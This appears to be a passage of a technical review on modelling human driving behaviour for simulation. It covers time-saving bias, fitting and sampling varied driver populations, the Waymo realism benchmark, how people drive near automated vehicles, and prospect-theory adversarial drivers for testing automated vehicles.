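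In *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, Peer examined how drivers' estimates of time saved affected the speeds they chose in hypothetical situations where they had to speed up from a fairly low speed to arrive on time. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, found that the bias also affected the speeds people chose in simulated driving. Participants drove a set distance at a given speed, then drove it again at the speed they thought would save exactly three minutes.

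Misjudging the time saved by driving faster can raise or lower a driver's speed, depending on what the driver is trying to do. Drivers who overestimate the saving will go too fast if they weigh each saved minute against danger, but too slowly if they need to save a fixed amount of time. At 100 km/h, a 30 km trip takes 18 minutes, and saving 3 minutes requires 120 km/h. A driver who thinks 110 km/h is enough saves only 1.6 minutes. When drivers speed up from a low speed, the error reverses, and a late driver who underestimates the saving will go faster than necessary.

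Time-saving bias, the misjudgement of how much time a change in speed saves, probably doesn't fully explain speeding. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior from time saving misperceptions* estimates that the bias costs a typical driver no more than 1.2 euro cents per kilometre. According to the Stockholm project, a speedometer that shows minutes per kilometre weakens or removes the bias. If fast drivers slow down when they use one on the same road with the same plans, misjudged time was part of the reason for their speed.

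### How much observed speeds can reveal

A driver recorded at 100 km/h might value time highly, have little fear of crashes, be running late, misjudge the time saved or be comfortable with a high level of felt risk. A modeller cannot tell these explanations apart from speed alone, even with recordings of a million different drivers.

Changes in fuel price are useful for testing models of speed choice because researchers know their size. In *No Need for Speed*, Hagedorn, Kösters and colleagues estimated how fuel prices affect speeds on the German Autobahn. A 10% price increase reduced speeds by about 0.5% on sections without a speed limit and 0.3% on sections with one. At 130 km/h, a 0.5% reduction is only about 0.65 km/h, but it shows that some drivers respond to a cost unrelated to how dangerous the road feels. A risk-allostasis model would have to treat the fuel price as a motive that shifts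 the driver's preferred range of perceived risk. The response doesn't distinguish plain utility theory from prospect theory, since both can include the cost of fuel.

The changes in the next table would distinguish the theories better, assuming that drivers estimate travel times correctly and that nobody penalises them for being late.

| Change | Plain utility | Prospect theory | Risk allostasis |
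|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers learn that a road is safer, but it feels the same | Faster | Faster, unless they are aiming to be just on time | No change |
| The planned arrival is slightly earlier | No change | Faster, if they can still make it | Faster only if hurry changes the preferred range |
| The planned arrival is far out of reach | No change | Little or no faster | Depends on how far hurry widens the range |

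Roadside detectors don't record when a driver planned to arrive, so the data must include information about the driver as well as the speed. *A hybrid speed choice model* (2022) combined a roadside survey of 1,026 drivers with the measured speeds of their vehicles. Drivers' attitudes, intentions and sense of control over their behaviour all helped to predict speed. A similar survey could ask when drivers had planned to arrive and how risky the drive felt. Repeating it with the same people on days when they were early, slightly late and very late would show whether their speed depends on the planned arrival time, the feeling of risk or neither.

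## Building a varied driver population around automated vehicles

A test of an automated vehicle may need hundreds of simulated drivers on the road at once. A modeller can build this population in six steps:

1. Decide which behaviour has to vary for the test.
2. Choose a model with parameters that change that behaviour.
3. Fit the model to many recorded drivers and draw whole drivers from the results.
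4. Add changes in each driver's behaviour over time.
5. Run the simulation, first with human drivers only and then with the automated vehicle.
6. Compare the human-only traffic with recordings that played no part in the fitting.

### Choosing what should vary

| Question for the test | Behaviour that must vary | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the driver behind hit the automated vehicle when it brakes? | Time gap, reaction time, misjudgement of the gap | Car-following with delays and perception errors |
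| Can it turn or merge across busy traffic? | Which gaps drivers accept, and when they decide | A decision model that includes timing |
| How will people drive near it on an empty road? | Desired speed | A speed-choice model |
| How will it change the capacity of a freeway? | Time gap and acceleration | The IDM with individually fitted values |

The psychological models are most useful when the test changes something that affects their parameters, such as a deadline or a distraction. In a study of capacity, they mostly add parameters that are hard to estimate.

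A wide spread in a psychological parameter can produce little variation in behaviour. In the prospect-theory car-following model, raising the crash weight from 1,000 to 10 million lengthens the gap at 20 m/s only from about 30 m to 46 m, because the crash weight is inside a logarithm. A parameter can also have no effect because a different rule controls the car, as with the risk sensitivity of many drivers in Kashifi's data. It is therefore worth testing every simulated driver in a few standard situations before the main run, such as steady following, catching up with a slower vehicle and a cut-in, to check how widely their gaps and braking vary.

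### Drawing whole drivers

Suppose the fitted drivers are the three prospect-theory drivers compared earlier, who look 3, 5 and 8 s ahead with speed uncertainties of 14.1%, 8.0% and 4.8%. All three follow at a net time gap of 1.8 s at 20 m/s.

If the program draws the time horizon and the speed uncertainty independently, it creates nine kinds of driver in equal numbers. The table gives their net time gaps in seconds:

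| Time horizon | Uncertainty 4.8% | Uncertainty 8.0% | Uncertainty 14.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.6 | 1.1 | **1.8** |
| 5 s | 1.1 | **1.8** | 3.1 |
| 8 s | **1.8** | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Only the drivers on the diagonal, in bold, resemble anyone in the data, even though each parameter has exactly the right distribution when checked separately. A third of the simulated drivers follow at 1.1 s or less, although no recorded driver did. If one of these drivers hits an automated vehicle from behind, the vehicle may have failed a test based on a situation that would never occur in real traffic.

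Using averages doesn't help, because a driver with the mean time horizon (5.3 s) and the mean uncertainty (9.0%) would keep a gap of 2.1 s, longer than that of any of the three real drivers. A joint normal distribution would preserve the tendency for long horizons to go with low uncertainty, but the relation between them is curved, so many draws would still not fit the curve.

The simplest remedy is to store each fitted driver as one row of a table and sample complete rows. With a few hundred rows, the modeller can add small random changes to avoid exact copies, then discard any new driver that behaves unlike the recorded ones in the standard situations. Sampling this way also preserves the multiple peaks and long tails that Kujanpää and colleagues found in the distributions of fitted IDM parameters.

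Fitted values also include estimation error, which makes drivers look more different than they are. For example, the desired time gaps that Kashifi fitted to simulator drivers had a standard deviation of 0.78 s. If the typical error in each estimate were 0.5 s, the true standard deviation would be √(0.78² − 0.5²) = 0.60 s.

Independent draws are common in practice. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, draws each driver's minimum gap, acceleration, braking, imperfection and reaction time from separate distributions. The resulting population is probably too uniform. Without the random imperfection, the middle 80% of these drivers would follow at time gaps of about 1.0 to 1.2 s at 26.3 m/s. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, the corresponding range was 1.0 to 2.4 s.

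### Variation within one driver

The truck study also shows why the time scale of variation matters. Its 63 participants each completed up to four drives of about eight minutes. When the researchers calculated the main outcomes over whole drives, differences between people accounted for 52–77% of the variance. But when they fitted a desired time gap to each episode of following, most of the variation in that gap was within drivers.

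These results are compatible because averaging over a drive reduces the effect of a driver's variation from one episode to the next. If differences between drivers account for 40% of the variance in single episodes, they account for 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60/4) = 73% of the variance in averages of four independent episodes.

A simulated driver therefore needs a lasting desired time gap, plus a deviation that changes from one episode to the next. In logarithms, which keep the time gap positive, the desired time gap $T_{ij}$ of driver $i$ in episode $j$ is

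$$\ln T_{ij}=\mu+u_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the population average, $u_i$ the driver's lasting difference from it and $e_{ij}$ the deviation in that episode. The random changes in acceleration that last about 20 s come on top of this. If the modeller has drawn the lasting value from fits to single short recordings, those fits already contain some of $e_{ij}$, and adding all of it again would exaggerate the variation.

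To check the balance, the modeller can split each simulated trajectory in half and fit both halves, as Kujanpää and colleagues did with real trajectories. The simulation contains too much within-driver variation if the two halves are less alike than those of a real driver, and too little if they are nearly identical.

### Running the simulation

A simulation needs enough drivers as well as enough kilometres. If one driver in 100 is dangerous, a simulation with 50 drivers has a 61% chance of including none. A simulation of 100,000 km without a crash is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three crashes per 100,000 km.

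When comparing two versions of an automated vehicle, the modeller should test both with the same simulated drivers, in the same order and with the same random deviations. Otherwise one version may look safer only because it happened to meet calmer drivers.

### Checks on the simulated traffic

| Check | What to compare with recordings | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap | Share of following time below 1 s and 1.5 s, for each driver | A correct average with the wrong number of tailgaters |
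| Speed | Spread of speeds on open road, and each driver's changes over time | Everyone near the limit, or drivers who change style every few seconds |
| Braking | Ordinary and emergency deceleration | Stops that no car could make, or gentle braking in an emergency |
| Flow and density | Capacity, breakdown and the growth of stop-and-go waves | A wrong capacity, or waves that grow in the wrong part of a platoon |
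| Near misses | Conflicts per kilometre, using one definition for both | None at all, or many in calm traffic |
| Crashes | Rate and circumstances | None however long the run, or crashes caused by a quirk of the equations |

The population of nine driver types would fail several of these checks. The three recorded drivers spent no time at gaps below 1.5 s, but a third of the simulated drivers always follow that closely. With 5 m vehicles travelling at 20 m/s, the flow would also be too low, falling from about 1,640 to 1,410 vehicles per hour per lane, because the very long gaps outweigh the very short ones. A correct flow is weaker evidence for a population than a wrong flow is against it, since the effects of tailgaters and overcautious drivers can cancel out.

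Near misses need an exact definition, and researchers often use time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The truck study counts a conflict whenever this stays at or below 1.5 s for one or more consecutive readings while the driver is moving at 2 m/s or more. If a driver is 16 m behind another vehicle and both are travelling at 20 m/s, there is no time to collision, however dangerous the gap, so the modeller should measure short gaps as well. As the share of automated trucks in the study rose from 20% to 80%, drivers spent much less time at short gaps, but the conflict rate showed no detectable change.

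Emergency braking should be checked separately, because a model that reproduces ordinary car-following can still get it wrong. The truck study cites an experiment by Berghaus and colleagues (2021), who fitted four car-following models to each driver in a simulator. When something momentarily shocked the drivers, they braked harder than any of the models predicted.

### The Waymo realism score

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, runs the best-known benchmark for simulated road users, the Open Sim Agents Challenge. In its current form, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, then generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist present. Waymo's *Challenges* page says the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard still accepts entries.

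The score measures how likely the recorded behaviour would be if the simulation were right. Suppose the program sorts the 32 simulated speeds of a car at one moment into ranges, and eight of them fall into the same range as its recorded speed. The estimated probability of the real speed is then 8/32, or 25%. The benchmark repeats this for features in three groups:

- *Motion:* speed, acceleration and turning.
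- *Interaction:* collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- *Use of the road:* leaving the road, distance from its edge and, since 2025, running red lights.

A weighted average gives a realism score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions carry extra weight.

| Simulated road users | Version of the score | Realism |
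|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 2025 | 0.399 |
| SUMO's rule-based drivers | 2024 | 0.653 |
| SMART, a learned model | 2024 | 0.751 |
| CNeVA, a learned model with adjustable behaviour | 2025 | 0.715 |
| TrajTok, a learned model | 2025 | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1, SMART with further training by reinforcement learning | 2025 | 0.786 |

The 2024 scores come from Liang, and the others come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

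Liang points out that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has millions. That percentage overstates how close the two are, because even road users who never change speed or direction score about 0.4. The group scores are more useful for finding faults. SUMO was weakest on motion (0.33, against 0.44 for SMART), so a modeller would look first at how its drivers accelerate and turn.

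This test can reveal a population that is too uniform, because the recorded values then often fall outside the range of all 32 simulations. But eight-second runs are too short to show whether a driver has a consistent style, so a program that gave every driver a new personality after each run would score no worse on the test.

The score is also poor evidence about crash rates. Recorded drivers hardly ever crash in such short clips, so simulated drivers who never crash do best on the collision measure. Good scores on other features can also offset crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated drivers learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. They scored 0.68, or 0.725 when the training also kept them close to some human data. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, although it collided more often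 and completed fewer journeys.

### How people drive around automated vehicles

Recent studies give some reason to expect that parameters fitted to all-human traffic will not carry over to driving near an automated vehicle.

In Reddy and Hoogendoorn's driving-simulator study, participants followed a vehicle that looked either automated or human-driven and drove in either an automated or a human style. They kept smaller minimum gaps and shorter desired time gaps behind automated vehicles. The study sensibly varied appearance and style separately, because a driver may react to the sight of an automated vehicle or simply to its smoother driving. *Driving simulator dataset on human driven vehicles' car following behaviour* (Reddy, Farah and Hoogendoorn, 2025) provides data from such an experiment, which modellers could also use to fit the psychological models.

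Time gaps can shorten without any change in the driver. *Beyond behavioural change* examined recordings from Lyft's automated vehicles and found that three other mechanisms contributed to the shorter time gaps behind them. In the IDM, for example, the normal driver from the first section keeps a time gap of 1.9 s at 25 m/s and 1.7 s at 20 m/s. If automated vehicles hold traffic to the lower speed, people will follow them more closely with the same parameters.

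The most direct evidence about cutting in comes from real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo vehicles with 3,172 in front of human drivers, all extracted from the same set of recordings. The median gap was 7.6 m in front of a Waymo vehicle and 9.6 m in front of a human driver. A similar difference remained between cut-ins at similar speeds (7.5 m and 9.3 m).

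| Gap when cutting in | In front of a Waymo vehicle | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5–10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit the caution of automated vehicles, or may correctly judge that such vehicles will slow down for them. They recommend that simulators use separate parameters for cut-ins in front of automated vehicles. The table shows that subtracting 2 m from every human gap would be the wrong adjustment, because it would increase the share of gaps under 5 m, which were rarer in front of Waymo vehicles.

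The shorter gaps may not make these cut-ins more dangerous. Drivers who cut in front of Waymo vehicles were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the vehicle behind them, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues describe this as a higher closing speed, but the gap grows when the car in front is faster. The distance measurements also need checking, because the median of the smallest distance during the lane change (12.1 m for Waymo vehicles) is larger than the median gap at one moment within it. Waymo vehicles also keep longer gaps in front of them, which may change who cuts in and where.

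The truck study found that the mix of vehicles can matter more than any change in drivers' habits. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time at gaps below 1.5 s when 20% of the generated vehicles were automated trucks, and 18.1% when 80% were. The share fell without drivers becoming more cautious, because they kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout and spent 48% of their following time behind one in the second case, compared with 8% in the first. If their habits were constant, these figures imply gaps below 1.5 s about 31% of the time behind other vehicles and 5% of the time behind trucks.

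That result may be about trucks rather than automation, since the comparison vehicles were not human-driven trucks. Earlier on-road studies that the paper reviews even found shorter gaps behind trucks than behind cars. The participants were aged 18 to 45 and wore virtual-reality headsets, in which people tend to underestimate distances, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other drivers or to real roads.

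The paper's car-following model multiplies each driver's desired time gap by a common factor when the vehicle ahead is a truck. The same method would work when that vehicle is automated. Until the evidence improves, a modeller can run the test with a factor of 1 (no change) and with a lower factor, then check whether the conclusion about the automated vehicle holds in both.

The prospect-theory model offers a more specific explanation. Drivers who trust an automated vehicle to hold a steady speed should be less uncertain about its speed. In the model, lowering that uncertainty from 8% to 6% shortens the net time gap at 20 m/s from 1.8 s to 1.4 s. In risk allostasis theory, the same drivers would feel less risk at any given gap, so they would move closer until the risk they felt returned to their preferred range. Following distance alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. None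 of these studies measured whether people yield differently to automated vehicles at junctions.

### An adversary that misjudges risk

A realistic population contains few dangerous drivers, so using it to find faults in an automated vehicle can take a long time. The alternative is an adversary, a simulated driver designed to create dangerous situations. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses prospect theory to create an adversary that crashes because it misjudges risk rather than deliberately.

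In Liu and colleagues' test, an automated vehicle moves into the path of a faster car in the next lane. This car, the adversary, can only accelerate or brake. It is controlled by a program that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they bring. The reward favours high speed and penalises collisions, and the program evaluates uncertain outcomes with prospect theory's value and weighting functions. Liu and colleagues set loss aversion to 1 so that the adversary would not drive too cautiously.

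They varied the probability-weighting exponent. An exponent of 0.9 leaves probabilities almost unchanged, while 0.1 distorts them severely. For comparison, they trained a hostile adversary, which receives a reward for crashing, and a conservative one without prospect theory. Each faced 1,600 starting positions and speeds, which the researchers divided into three zones:

- *Hesitant:* the adversary is close and much faster, so a crash happens only if it slows down and misses its chance to pass.
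- *Crazy:* it is far back and only slightly faster, so it has to accelerate aggressively to hit the automated vehicle.
- *Reasonable:* all other starts, where an ordinary misjudgement could cause a crash.

| Adversary | Hesitant | Reasonable | Crazy | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 57% | 2% | 0% | 168 |
| Hostile | 100% | 100% | 77% | 1,392 |
| Prospect theory, exponent 0.9 | 12% | 31% | 0% | 167 |
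| Prospect theory, exponent 0.1 | 3% | 69% | 3% | 323 |

The conservative adversary and the one with an exponent of 0.9 had almost the same number of collisions, 168 and 167, but very different numbers in the reasonable zone. Based on the reported percentages, about 10 of the conservative adversary's collisions were in that zone, compared with about 134 for the other. The hostile adversary crashed from nearly every start, so a developer can learn little from its collisions about which faults matter.

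However, an exponent of 0.1 does not describe a plausible person. It gives a 99% chance of a crash a weight of less than 1%, whereas the median exponent for losses among Tversky and Kahneman's students, 0.69, would give that chance a weight of about 95%. Below an exponent of about 0.28, the weight also no longer always rises with probability. At 0.1, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.2%, less than the 0.5% for a 1% chance. Liu and colleagues assume that the weight always rises with probability when they argue that their training is stable.

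The exponent is also not a general measure of recklessness, because a driver with an exponent of 0.69 would be careful in everyday traffic, where a crash is unlikely, but bold when a crash was almost certain.

The researchers set the zones using their own judgement of what is reasonable, not a comparison with real crashes. The printed formulas contain two minus signs that together would count losses as gains, so anyone who codes the method should remove one. The adversary is useful for finding situations in which an automated vehicle fails, but a tester would need to know how often such drivers and starting positions occur on real roads to turn its collisions into a crash rate.

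### Drivers who receive advice

Sharma and colleagues used prospect theory to model a different choice, whether drivers follow advice from a connected vehicle. Such a vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment and may, for example, tell the driver to slow down for a queue still out of sight. A simulation in which every driver complies would overstate the benefit of this advice.

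Suppose a driver who follows the advice is certain to lose 3 s, while one who ignores it has a 0.5% chance of a conflict as bad as losing 400 s. The average loss from ignoring the advice is only 2 s, so a driver who maximises expected value ignores it. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the method from the junction example gives following the advice a value of −5.9 and ignoring it a value of −11.0, so the driver complies. Varying loss aversion would not make some drivers refuse, because no outcome is a gain, but differences in probability weighting or in how much drivers trust the advice could.

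### Learned drivers and hybrids

For ordinary traffic over a few seconds, learned driver models are more realistic than SUMO's rules. These benchmark comparisons did not include a prospect-theory or risk-allostasis model, so such a model could score higher or lower than SUMO's rules. Learned models can also be unrealistic. Kujanpää and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, to predict changes of speed in the NGSIM recordings without any information about the individual driver. The model made large errors even on its training data, and the errors built up in simulation.

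Errors can also build up over longer runs of more advanced models. Liang simulated traffic for 60 s and measured how often vehicles collided or left the road:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| SMART | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| TrafficBots v1.5, another learned model | 25.1% | 15.3% |

Liang concludes that rule-based drivers are more stable over time. The evidence is strong in the comparison with TrafficBots but mixed in the comparison with SMART, whose drivers left the road more often than the rule-based drivers but collided slightly less. SMART's drivers can still make serious mistakes. In one example, they turned left across oncoming traffic without yielding, and several cars crashed.

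Control used to be the clearest advantage of models with named parameters, but newer learned models have narrowed the gap. CNeVA lets the user adjust several aspects of behaviour separately, but is less realistic than SMART-R1. *ECoSim* (2026) accepts sketches, text instructions or numerical codes, and can transfer one driver's behaviour to another in a similar situation. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses a single training reward that balances realism against reaching a specified goal.

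An engineer can set a driver model trained on recordings to reach a certain place or drive in a certain way. It is harder to make it simulate a driver who is late, or who has misjudged the gap while on the phone, because the recordings do not include those labels. A psychological model lets the engineer set such conditions directly through its parameters, but the result is only as good as the link between those parameters and real behaviour.

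Crashes are rare, which makes them difficult for both learned and psychological models. Learned models have few crashes to learn from, and some of the crashes they simulate are just model errors. Psychological models can produce crashes for a stated reason, such as a slow reaction, but the modeller still has to show that real drivers crash for that reason and about as often.

Rahmani and colleagues' survey has a separate category for methods that build theories of attention and risk perception into learned models. Liu and colleagues' adversary is one example. It uses prospect theory to value outcomes and a neural network to choose the acceleration.

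A hybrid could also represent psychology as errors in what the driver perceives. A learned driver model could be given misjudged gaps and delayed information, as in van Lint and Calvert's framework, and would keep its realistic steering and lane changes. The model might respond strangely to inputs unlike any in its training data, so the modeller should increase the distortion gradually and compare the simulated driving with recordings of distracted drivers.

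Another option is to train a driver model that takes each person's measured time gap and typical braking as inputs. An engineer could then request a driver who follows closely and brakes late, without having to decide whether that driver is confident, in a hurry or unafraid of crashing. The training data would need long recordings of each person, so that the model could measure a driver's habits on one stretch of road and predict their behaviour on another.
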